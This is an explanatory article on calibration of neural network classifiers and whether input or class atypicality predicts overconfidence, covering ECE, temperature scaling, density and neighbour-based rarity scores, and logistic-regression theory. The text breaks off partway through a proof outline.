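# Does atypicality predict overconfidence in neural networks?

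## Confidence, calibration and atypicality

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or news articles, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. With each answer they output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the answer is right. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its real rate of success. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease and should hand over to a human doctor when its confidence is low. An overconfident network would hand over too rarely.

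Neural networks may be more overconfident on some inputs than on others. Some inputs resemble few of the training examples, and some belong to classes with few training examples. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Confidence* (2023), called both kinds of rarity atypicality and argued that users should consider it alongside confidence because overconfidence grows with it. Networks are often less accurate on rare inputs, but this alone doesn't show that they are more overconfident on them, because their confidence may drop by the same amount as their accuracy.

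### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z(k) is the logit of class k, then

P(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, dog or toad, and gives one photograph the logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's prediction is "cat" and its confidence is 0.84, the largest of the three probabilities.

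Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so even a photograph of a bicycle would get probabilities for cat, dog and toad, and one of them could easily be high.

### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for every confidence level p,

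P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, which is not enough to show whether a confidence of 0.8 was correct. A group is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

In a finite test set hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With n predictions in all and n(m) of them in bin m,

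ECE = Σₘ (n(m) / n) × |accuracy(m) − average confidence(m)|

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a toy case of nine animal pictures. Five bins of equal width cover the range from 0 to 1, and the nine predictions fall into the upper three:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | +0.045 |
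| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | −0.0625 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | +0.200 |

The ECE is (2/9 × 0.045) + (4/9 × 0.0625) + (3/9 × 0.200), or about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model misclassified a dog as a toad with a confidence of 0.92.

ECE ignores the sign of each gap. In the table, the middle bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but all three increase ECE. With the signs kept, the nine predictions are overconfident by only 0.049 on average. A high ECE for a group of inputs therefore does not by itself show overconfidence in that group. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18. And because absolute values cannot cancel, chance variation in a bin with few predictions counts as calibration error. This affects any study of rare cases, because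 there are few of them to fill the bins.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found substantial overconfidence in real networks. A 110-layer network tested on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for a much older five-layer network. They attributed this partly to training, which minimises the negative log-likelihood, or minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Once a large network gets almost every training example right, it can still reduce this penalty by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. As a result, its confidence on new examples exceeds its accuracy on them.

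In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that they were underconfident instead. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. Overconfidence across the whole test set can therefore no longer be assumed. In an underconfident model, an effect of rarity might appear only as less underconfidence on rare inputs than on common ones.

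### Temperature scaling

Recalibration adjusts a miscalibrated model's probabilities without retraining the model. The simplest widely used method is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.

If two classes have logits 2.2 and 0, the odds are about 9 to 1, since exp(2.2) is about 9, and the probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 1.1 and 0. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the odds fall to about 3 to 1 and the probabilities become about 0.75 and 0.25. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so the predictions and the accuracy do not change.

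Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. With this small change, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013, and Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's from 0.094 to 0.016.

But T is the same for all inputs, so in a problem with two classes, any two inputs with equal confidence before scaling have equal confidence after it. If a two-class model with a confidence of 0.9 is right on 95% of common inputs and 75% of rare ones, no temperature can correct its confidence on both groups. With more classes, the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but still not on how rare the input is.

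### Two kinds of atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues give one definition for inputs and another for classes. The atypicality of an input x is

a(x) = −max over y of log P(x | y)

Here P(x | y) is the density of class y at x, which is high if the class has many examples close to x. The atypicality score is the negative logarithm of this density for the class in which x fits best, so an input scores high only if it is unusual for every class.

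Two inputs can have the same confidence but different atypicality. In an invented example, one photograph has a density of 0.01 among dogs and 0.0001 among cats, so its atypicality is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Another has densities of 0.0001 and 0.000001, so its atypicality is 9.2. Both photographs are 100 times more likely under "dog" than under "cat", so if the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 in both cases. Atypicality depends on the level of the densities, which can't be determined from the ratio that confidence depends on.

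A model with exactly the right probabilities would be calibrated on both photographs, so atypicality would not help predict overconfidence. The basic reason to suspect that rarity matters is that a real network has to estimate these probabilities, and it had fewer training examples similar to the rarer photograph.

The true density of a photograph is unknown, so researchers estimate it, usually from the vectors the network uses to represent its inputs. The absolute values of these estimates mean little, so studies mostly rank inputs by them and compare groups from different parts of the ranking.

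The atypicality of a class y is simpler:

a(y) = −log P(y)

where P(y) is the share of the training data that belongs to y. A class that makes up half the data scores 0.7, and a class that makes up one example in a thousand scores 6.9.

The two scores can differ because a(x) does not depend on how common the class is. For example, a standard photograph of a rarely photographed orchid belongs to a rare class but may be typical of that class. A photograph of an origami dog is an atypical input from a common class.

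Input atypicality can be measured as soon as the input arrives, but class atypicality depends on the true label, which is unknown at the moment of prediction. Studies that sort test cases by true class therefore use information the model didn't have. This alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy, so evidence about rare classes has to be read differently from evidence about rare inputs. An example that Pavlovic uses to show a weakness of ECE also shows how such a gap arises. Seven of ten pictures show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad, and a model answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its accuracy is also 0.7, so its ECE is 0. But when the same predictions are sorted by true class, the model is underconfident by 0.3 on the cats and overconfident by 0.7 on the dogs and the toad.

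The vocabulary comes from psychology. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked why people find some members of a category more typical than others. They told participants, for example, that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese is less of one. Students listed the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, such as fruit and furniture. The more attributes an item shared with the rest of its category, the more typical other people had rated it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Typical items also shared less with neighbouring categories. Frequency explained little of the difference; according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people see rugs as often as tables, but a table is a much more typical piece of furniture. The machine-learning score is also based on resemblance, but it counts how many similar examples the data contain and does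 not account for overlap with other categories. An animal halfway between a dog and a wolf would be a poor example of either for Rosch and Mervis, yet it can have low atypicality if the training data contain many animals like it.

### Rare is not the same as out of distribution

Much of the literature on unfamiliar inputs uses another term, "out of distribution". An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a picture of an aeroplane shown to a network that learned only cats and dogs. An input is either out of distribution or not, whereas atypicality is a matter of degree. Yuksekgonul and colleagues stress that atypicality also applies within the training distribution. For example, a rare breed of dog or a patient with an uncommon form of a disease can come from the same population as the training data.

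Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the distinction mathematically. Judging whether x came from another source requires comparing how likely x is under that source and under the training distribution, so the training density alone is not enough. Their example uses two bell curves of equal width, with the training data centred on 0 and the foreign data centred on 2. The points 2 and −2 are equally far from the training centre, so they are equally atypical. But 2 is about seven times likelier under the foreign source than under the training source, so it is probably foreign, while −2 is about 400 times less likely under the foreign source, so it is almost certainly a rare case from the training source.

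Experiments with foreign data often change the classes or the image quality as well as how rare the inputs are, so they test something related but not identical to atypicality.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

A network's confidence can be low for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, so that it fits several classes however many similar examples the network saw in training. Or the input may be rare, so that the network saw few similar examples. More training data of the same kind would help only if the input is rare.

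Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had accepted more than one label, such as scenes with several objects. Classifiers were clearly less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, although both kinds came from the training distribution. Measures of uncertainty barely separated the multi-label photographs from images of unknown classes, scoring only around 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

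High confidence is ambiguous in the same way. The network may have seen many similar training examples, or it may be extrapolating from features that happened to separate the classes it learned. In the same study, confidence was about as high for pictures of striped textures, which were unlike the training data, as for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues combine the two scores into four cases. They illustrate them with pictures from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The names in the table are theirs:

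| | Typical input | Atypical input |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Reliable: a golden retriever | Extrapolation: a toy hog |
| **Low confidence** | Ambiguous: a picture that is both a hog and a comic book | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

The network is confident about the golden retriever, and the many similar dogs in the training data support that confidence. It is equally confident about the toy hog, but the training data contained nothing similar, so that confidence may be wrong. A user who sees only the confidence cannot tell the two cases apart.

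The comic-book hog rightly gets low confidence because two of the available labels are correct. A person could resolve the ambiguity by saying which label they meant. The origami hog also gets low confidence, but because the training data contained no origami hogs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues expect more errors and worse calibration on inputs like this, which are unlike the training data.

The pictures only illustrate these expectations. The definition of the "untrustworthy" case doesn't imply that its confidence is wrong. If a network gives origami animals a confidence of 0.4 and gets 40% of them right, it is calibrated on origami. Measurements are needed to show whether networks behave this way.

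Ambiguity also affects how calibration is measured. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard recalibration methods assume a single correct label for each example. If an image is labeled "comic book", the answer "hog" counts as an error, even though a reasonable person might have given it. If unusual images are also harder for annotators to label, some apparent overconfidence on rare inputs may come from the labels.

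### What the evidence has to show

Comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare inputs does not show whether rarity predicts overconfidence. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 on common inputs, of which it gets 90% right, and 0.6 on rare inputs, of which it gets 60% right. Rarity predicts errors here but not overconfidence, because the model's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

Comparing the ECE of the two groups is better but still not enough. Many models are less well calibrated at middling confidence than near 1, where accuracy has little room to exceed confidence. If rare inputs more often receive middling confidence, their ECE will be higher even if rarity has no effect on calibration at a given confidence level.

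Conversely, the overall ECE can be 0 even when miscalibration depends strongly on rarity. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. It uses proximity, a score between 0 and 1 that is high when an input's nearest neighbours are close, so low proximity means high atypicality. Half of the inputs have high proximity, and the model gets 90% of those right. The other half have low proximity, and it gets 50% right. Every input receives a confidence of 0.7, which is also the average accuracy. The model is underconfident by 0.2 on the common half and overconfident by 0.2 on the rare half, but these errors cancel inside the bin, so the ECE is 0.

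The remedy is to hold confidence fixed. Xiong and colleagues count a model as free of this bias only if, at each level of confidence, its accuracy is the same at every level of proximity. A model that was too confident by the same amount everywhere would pass, and should, because its overconfidence is unrelated to rarity and one correction could serve all inputs. The same test can be used for rare classes, by checking whether rarer cases are right less often among predictions made at equal confidence, though the warning about sorting by true label still applies.

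## How atypicality is estimated

Comparing common and rare inputs at equal confidence requires a rarity score for each input. These scores are estimates, and which inputs count as rare can depend on the estimator.

### Gaussians fitted to embeddings

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, far too many for a direct density estimate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore use embeddings, the shorter vectors by which a network represents its inputs. These come from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that produces the logits. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, an embedding has 2,048 numbers.

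They model the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around a centre. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training set through the network and record the embedding of each example.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get its centre, μ(c).
3. Subtract from each embedding the centre of its class, pool these differences across all classes and compute their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely embeddings spread in each direction.
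4. For a new input with embedding e, measure the distance to every centre in units of that spread, and keep the smallest.

The score is

a(x) = ½ min over c of (e − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ(c)) + constant

The constant is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. The quantity inside the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which Li and colleagues say is also a common score for out-of-distribution detection.

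All classes share one covariance matrix, Σ. In ResNet-50, a separate matrix for each class would have about 2.1 million distinct entries, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images from which to estimate them. Sharing Σ assumes that every class has the same spread. Photographs of restaurants vary more than photographs of tennis balls, so an ordinary photograph of a restaurant may be scored as atypical.

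In an invented example, a network represents each photograph by two numbers. The training set has four cats, at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and four dogs, at (8, 1), (8, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). The centres are (0, 0) for cats and (6, 0) for dogs. Every photograph is 2 from its class's centre along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so the variances are 4 and 1. Within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated. The squared distance to a centre is therefore the squared difference in the first coordinate divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second. The constant is log 2π + ½ log 4, or about 2.53.

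For a new photograph at (0, 3), the squared distance to the cats is 0 + 9 = 9 and to the dogs 36/4 + 9 = 18. The smaller is 9, and half of it plus the constant gives an atypicality of 7.03. The table adds three more photographs, with the probability of "cat" that Bayes' rule gives if the Gaussians are right and the classes equally common:

| Embedding | Atypicality | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
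| (0, 0), the centre of the cats | 2.53 | 0.989 |
| (0, 3) | 7.03 | 0.989 |
| (−3, 0), on the far side from the dogs | 3.66 | 0.9999 |
| (3, 0), halfway to the dogs | 3.66 | 0.5 |

The first two photographs get the same confidence, although one is far more atypical, because changing the second coordinate moves a photograph away from both classes equally. The last two are equally atypical, but only the one halfway between the classes is ambiguous. The photograph at (−3, 0) is less typical than one at the centre of the cats but gets higher confidence, because moving away from the dogs raises the odds of "cat" even where the training set has few cats.

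### Distances to neighbours

Embeddings don't always form bell-shaped clouds. As an alternative that assumes no shape, Yuksekgonul and colleagues average the distances from an input's embedding to its 5 nearest training examples. A larger average means higher atypicality.

The distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example can be used to estimate the density of the data around that input. If this distance is r and there are n training examples, a ball of radius r around the input holds a share k/n of the data. Dividing that share by the ball's volume, which is proportional to r to the power d in d dimensions, gives the density estimate. Its negative logarithm is d × log r plus a constant, so ranking inputs from smallest to largest r also ranks them from highest to lowest estimated density. The density values themselves are hardly usable, because in 2,048 dimensions a 1% increase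 in r lowers the estimate by a factor of about 700 million.

Xiong and colleagues compute their proximity score from an average distance too:

D(x) = exp(−average distance to the K nearest neighbours)

The proximity score uses K = 10 and the Euclidean distance between penultimate-layer embeddings. The exponential keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling all of a network's embeddings and halving the weights of its last layer leaves every prediction unchanged but squares every proximity, so 0.24 becomes 0.06. The ranking stays the same, but a proximity of 0.2 in one network is not equivalent to 0.2 in another.

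Xiong and colleagues also search for neighbours in a held-out validation set instead of the training set, because anyone who recalibrates a model already has a validation set. This makes little difference to the score if both sets come from the same population. But a long-tailed training set may come with a validation set in which all classes are equally frequent. A class with few training examples then has as many potential neighbours as any other, so proximity does not reflect its rarity in training.

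When the neighbours come from the training set instead, the score mixes the two kinds of atypicality. If a class has only three training examples, at least two of a photograph's five nearest neighbours must come from other classes, so even an ordinary photograph of that class looks atypical.

The Gaussian score's definition leaves out class frequency, but class frequency still has some effect on the score through the estimated centres. If the Gaussian model holds in d dimensions and a class's centre is estimated from n examples, a new member of the class lies at an expected squared distance of d × (1 + 1/n) from that centre. With 2,048 dimensions, that is about 2,050 for a class with 1,000 examples and 2,458 for a class with 5. The standard deviation between inputs is only around 64 in the larger class, so nearly every member of the smaller class would look unusual. In long-tailed data, an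 input can therefore have high atypicality just because its class is rare.

The two approaches also rank some points differently in the example with eight training animals. The average distance to the two nearest animals is 1.41 for the photographs at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), 2.24 for the centre of the cats and 2.83 for (0, 3). Both scores rank (0, 3) last. But the Gaussian score ranks the centre of the cats as the most typical point, while neighbour distance ranks it behind the point halfway to the dogs. This is because the four cats lie around the centre, with none close to it.

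### Class counts

Class atypicality depends only on how often each class appears in the training labels. Each tenfold drop in a class's frequency adds 2.3 to its score. All classes in a balanced dataset have the same score, so the measure is useful only when class sizes differ.

Label counts have negligible estimation error, but they can't identify a rare group that has no label of its own. If a dataset gives the common and very rare forms of a skin disease the same label, every case is scored as the common disease.

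### The likelihood of a prompt

Language models generate text by assigning probabilities to it, so they come with an atypicality score built in. A model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. The probability of the text is the product of these, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues use its negative logarithm:

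a(x) = −Σₜ log P(token t | earlier tokens)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6, which makes 7.6.

They applied this to Alpaca 7B, an open language model, which they asked to sort news articles into four categories. A short item about Delta Air Lines preparing for bankruptcy scored 171.50, lower than about 99% of the prompts. An item about a tennis tournament and a Houston businessman known as "Mattress Mack" scored 353.45, higher than about 94% of them.

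Scores this large must be sums over tokens, because even a model that guessed uniformly over a 32,000-token vocabulary would average only 10.4 per token. The code that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published is consistent with this. Its example negates the log-likelihood the model returns for each prompt and does not divide by length.

A summed score grows with the length of the text. A prompt of 100 tokens that add 2 each scores 200, while a prompt of 300 tokens that add 1 each scores 300, even though each token in the longer prompt is easier to predict. The two news items are about equally long, at some 30 words each, so their scores differ mostly because of the tennis item's unusual names, rare adverbs and garbled apostrophes. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used film reviews, which range from a few lines to several pages, and ranking these by summed likelihood may largely rank them by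 length. If a model is more overconfident on long reviews for some other reason, atypicality would wrongly appear to be the cause.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect but introduces a smaller one. Every prompt in a task opens with the same instruction, which adds the same amount to each summed score and so doesn't affect the ranking. Averaging moves each score towards the predictability of the instruction, and the shift is larger for short texts than for long ones. Averaging over only the tokens of the article or review would avoid this.

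Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate a class's atypicality as the model's negative log-likelihood of the label itself. This differs from a class count, because renaming a category from "Technology" to "Gadgetry" would change its atypicality even if it contained the same articles.

### What an embedding leaves out

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate atypicality from the embeddings of the same network that makes the predictions, so the score depends on the model as well as the data. Two networks trained on the same photographs can place the same origami dog at different distances from the other images. The network's last layer also computes the logits from the embedding, so atypicality and confidence are both summaries of the same vector.

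Training mainly teaches a network to represent differences that help separate its classes. A network trained to distinguish cats from trucks could do well using only ears and wheels, and it would then place a dog among the cats. Mapping different inputs to nearly the same embedding is called feature collapse. When it happens, no score computed from the embedding can be used to distinguish those inputs.

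Li and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training a small network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with those of the cats. Ranking by Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Gaussian estimator would therefore count dogs as typical inputs.

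Larger networks have the problem in a milder form. Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers and trained a linear classifier on each one's embeddings to separate ImageNet photographs from foreign images. The linear classifiers were given labelled examples of both kinds, which no real detector has, but they still could not cleanly separate the harder collections of foreign images from the ImageNet photographs.

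Mahalanobis distance has a second weakness. It rescales all directions of the embedding to equal variance, so a direction irrelevant to the question counts as much as a useful one. Keeping only the 32 to 256 directions that best helped detect a given out-of-distribution dataset improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that suited one dataset made detection worse on the others, so nobody could choose them in advance. An input may therefore score as atypical because of a feature unrelated to its class.

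These faults could make a study underestimate or overestimate the effect of rarity on overconfidence. If collapse makes unfamiliar inputs look typical, their overconfidence is counted in the typical group, and the measured effect of rarity shrinks. A network may also place an image far from every class because it failed to process the image properly, even though the training set has plenty of similar ones. The network will often be wrong about such an image, and researchers will mistakenly attribute the error to rarity.

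### Objections to density

Even with a perfect embedding, low density may not be the right definition of "rare". Density estimates on raw images gave the first reason for doubt. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to assign likelihoods to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles. Li and colleagues list other studies with similar results, and give this as one reason they don't think generative models avoid the problems with classifiers.

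A Gaussian shows how a point can have a high density and still be unlike the data. In 1,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, where it is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at an ordinary draw. Yet almost no draws land near the centre. Their squared distances from it cluster around 1,000, nearly all between 850 and 1,150, because there is far more volume away from the centre than close to it. Images of house numbers, which are smoother and more uniform than photographs of animals, plausibly sit in a similar position relative to CIFAR-10, so they would appear highly typical if measured by negative log-density.

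In information theory, the typical set is the region where nearly all draws from a distribution fall. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that their atypicality is a different notion. In principle, their Gaussian score would rank an input as the most typical of all if its embedding fell almost exactly on a class centre, even if no training example was near it. Neighbour distance handles this case better, because the distance would be large.

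Le Lan and Dinh (2021) made a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Density is the amount of data per unit of space, so it changes when the units change, even if it is known exactly. Suppose x measures how furry an animal looks, from 0 to 1, and has density 2x. An animal at 0.3 has a density of 0.6 and one at 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the second counts as three times as typical as the first. If we record the fourth power of x instead, the animals stay in the same order and no information is lost, but the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is 5.6 for the first animal and 0.6 for the second. The first now counts as nine times as typical as the second.

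A change of coordinates does not affect confidence, because it multiplies the density of every class at a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio between classes. The Gaussian atypicality ranking also stays the same under any stretching or rotation of the embedding, because Σ changes along with it, but a nonlinear change can reorder the inputs, and each layer of a network applies one. Atypicality is therefore always relative to the coordinates of a particular layer. This is a weaker notion than rarity in the world, but it is hardly arbitrary, because the network bases its answers on those coordinates.

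The objection largely doesn't apply to text, since a language model gives sequences of tokens actual probabilities instead of densities. But length is still a problem, because a text's probability falls as it gets longer. Ratios can help with both problems. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the likelihood of a text under a pretrained language model with its likelihood under a version fine-tuned on the familiar data. A long or oddly spelled text is improbable under both models, so much of the effect of length and spelling cancels. But the ratio tests which source a text came from, so it should classify a rare text from the familiar source as familiar.

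The same distinction limits the criticism by Li and colleagues. They distinguish detecting foreign inputs from detecting outliers, which differ markedly from other inputs but may simply lie in sparse regions of the training distribution. Atypicality measures are meant to identify exactly those outliers, so the main complaint, that distance does not prove foreign origin, does not apply to them, although feature collapse is still a problem.

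### How far the estimators agree

*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compares five ways to score how well a dataset represents an example. Two of them measure how stable a model's answer is, one when someone alters the image slightly and the other when training continues on other data. Two more use the agreement among many models and the models' average confidence. The fifth measures how much privacy-protecting noise training can include before the resulting models misclassify the example. On four image datasets, the five rankings correlated strongly and hardly depended on the type of network. Other candidate scores, such as the order in which a network learned the examples, did change with its architecture.

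People broadly agreed with the rankings. In an online study with 400 participants, those asked to pick the worst example of a class from nine images mostly chose one that the scores ranked low. People also agreed more on bad examples than on good ones. When 50 people saw the same nine images, 80% chose the same worst image, but only 27% chose the same best one.

This agreement is of limited use for the question of overconfidence, because none of the five scores is a density or a neighbour distance, and one is confidence itself. The strongest correlation was between confidence and agreement among models, so a ranking by either could not show whether rarity adds anything to confidence. The cases where the scores disagree are more informative. Handwritten 1s got very high confidence, although tiny changes could flip the answer. All the 1s written with serifs were among the examples that most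 models handled well but the privacy-preserving models did not. Some outliers were ambiguous or mislabelled rather than rare in the relevant sense.

The comparison between the Gaussian score and neighbour distance, the two estimators that matter most here, is indirect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the Gaussian score in their main experiments and also report results with neighbour distance. But results for whole groups of images can look alike even if the two scores order individual images quite differently. In the invented example of the cats and dogs, the most typical place differs between the two scores.

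## What theory shows for rare inputs

Theory explains why one simple model, logistic regression, should be more overconfident on rare inputs, though the predicted effect is small. An atypicality score doesn't explain this because it only ranks inputs by rarity.

### The ideal predictor is calibrated on rare inputs

Take two classes, labelled 1 and 0, and let p*(x) be the true probability that input x has label 1. Now pick any group of inputs by looking only at the inputs themselves, such as all origami dogs or the 1% of photographs with the lowest density. Among the members with p*(x) = 0.8, each has an 80% chance of label 1, so on average 80% of them have it. In symbols,

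P(Y = 1 | p*(X) = p, X in the group) = p

The size of the group does not matter. A predictor that outputs p*(x) is therefore calibrated on rare inputs as well as common ones.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove this and a more general version. A predictor can use much less information than the full input and still be calibrated in every group, as long as that information includes the input's group and the predictor gives the exact probability of the outcome given that information. In the extreme case, a predictor that always gives the group's average is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell members of the same group apart.

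The argument fails for inputs grouped by true class, because the class is not part of the input. It can also fail if the predictor receives only an embedding that doesn't separate rare inputs from common ones. The exact probability given that embedding is an average over both kinds, and it may be too high or too low for the rare ones.

Miscalibration on rare inputs must therefore come from imperfect learning, either because the model had too little data or because it cannot represent the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues also limit how large it can be. If a model's average squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by some excess, then

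calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess / the group's share of the population)

With an excess of 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.03 in a group that makes up half the population, 0.2 in one that makes up 1%, and 0.63 in one that makes up 0.1%. The limit is higher for smaller groups because large errors in them barely change the average loss that training minimises. But this is only an upper limit, so rare groups may still be well calibrated. The formula also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

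### Why logistic regression is overconfident

Logistic regression multiplies each of the d numbers in an input by a weight and adds the products to get a logit. It then applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to get the probability of label 1. The last layer of a two-class network does the same with an embedding. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that logistic regression is overconfident even in conditions that favour it:

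- The inputs come from a Gaussian in d dimensions whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- An input x has label 1 with probability σ(w·x), where w is a fixed vector of true weights. Logistic regression is therefore exactly the right model.
- Training finds the weights ŵ that minimise the negative log-likelihood on n examples, with no penalty for large weights.
- Both n and d are large, and n is many times larger than d.

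Under these conditions, accuracy is lower than confidence at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the training data roughly halves it.

The overconfidence comes from error in the fitted weights. Each of the d weights is slightly off, and these errors form a vector nearly perpendicular to w, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Adding this error vector to w makes ŵ longer than w and tilts it away from w. For a new input, part of the logit then comes from the error and is unrelated to the label. When the logit is large, the error has usually contributed to its size, so the true logit tends to be smaller.

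If θ is the angle between w and ŵ, and z is the logit for confidence p, the gap is

gap(p) = p − E[σ(m + ‖w‖ sin θ × Z)], with m = z × ‖w‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖

Here m is the average true logit of the inputs that receive confidence p. Z is a standard Gaussian variable that represents the part of the true logit the model misses because ŵ points in a slightly wrong direction.

Suppose w has length 1 and there are 20 training examples per dimension. The approximations that Bai and colleagues derive then put the length of ŵ at about 1.2 and cos θ at about 0.9. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. The true logits of these inputs average only 0.75 × 2.20 = 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.839, and they vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.44. The sigmoid flattens at high logits, so a lower logit costs more probability than an equally higher one gains.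 This brings the average probability down to 0.830. The same calculation at other confidence levels gives:

| Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.572 | 0.028 |
| 0.73 | 0.671 | 0.059 |
| 0.85 | 0.777 | 0.073 |
| 0.90 | 0.830 | 0.070 |
| 0.95 | 0.894 | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 0.966 | 0.024 |

The gap grows at first and then shrinks, because accuracy approaches 1 along with confidence.

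Bai and colleagues checked their theory in simulations with 100 dimensions and between 400 and 10,000 training examples. The predicted and simulated curves were almost identical. Logistic regression was also overconfident when they trained it on the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, data that are neither Gaussian nor labelled by a logistic model. The overconfidence was greater when they replaced the labels with random draws from the fitted model, which made logistic regression the right model again.

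The result has exceptions. If the number of dimensions stays fixed while the amount of data grows without limit, the gap at a given confidence is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Penalising large weights generally reduces overconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the model underconfident, but only slightly and only at confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

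None of this involves rarity yet. The formula gives one gap for each confidence level, averaged over all the inputs that receive it.

### A theorem about atypical inputs

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the same model and define the atypicality of an input as ‖x‖²/2. For these Gaussian inputs, this is the negative log-density up to a constant, so longer vectors are rarer. They sort the inputs by atypicality into K groups of equal size and prove in Theorem 3.1 that overconfidence, as they measure it, increases from each group to the next. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a large n, a small ratio d/n and a short true weight vector.

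The proof has four steps:

1. For small d/n, the gap at logit z is approximately d/n × (c₁ × zσ′(z) − c₂ × σ″(z)). Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid and σ″ is the rate at which that slope changes.
2. Both zσ′(z) and −σ″(z) increase as z goes from 0 to 1, so the gap grows with confidence in this range.
3. The length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction. An input twice as long as another in the same direction has twice the logit, so longer inputs tend to get more extreme confidences.
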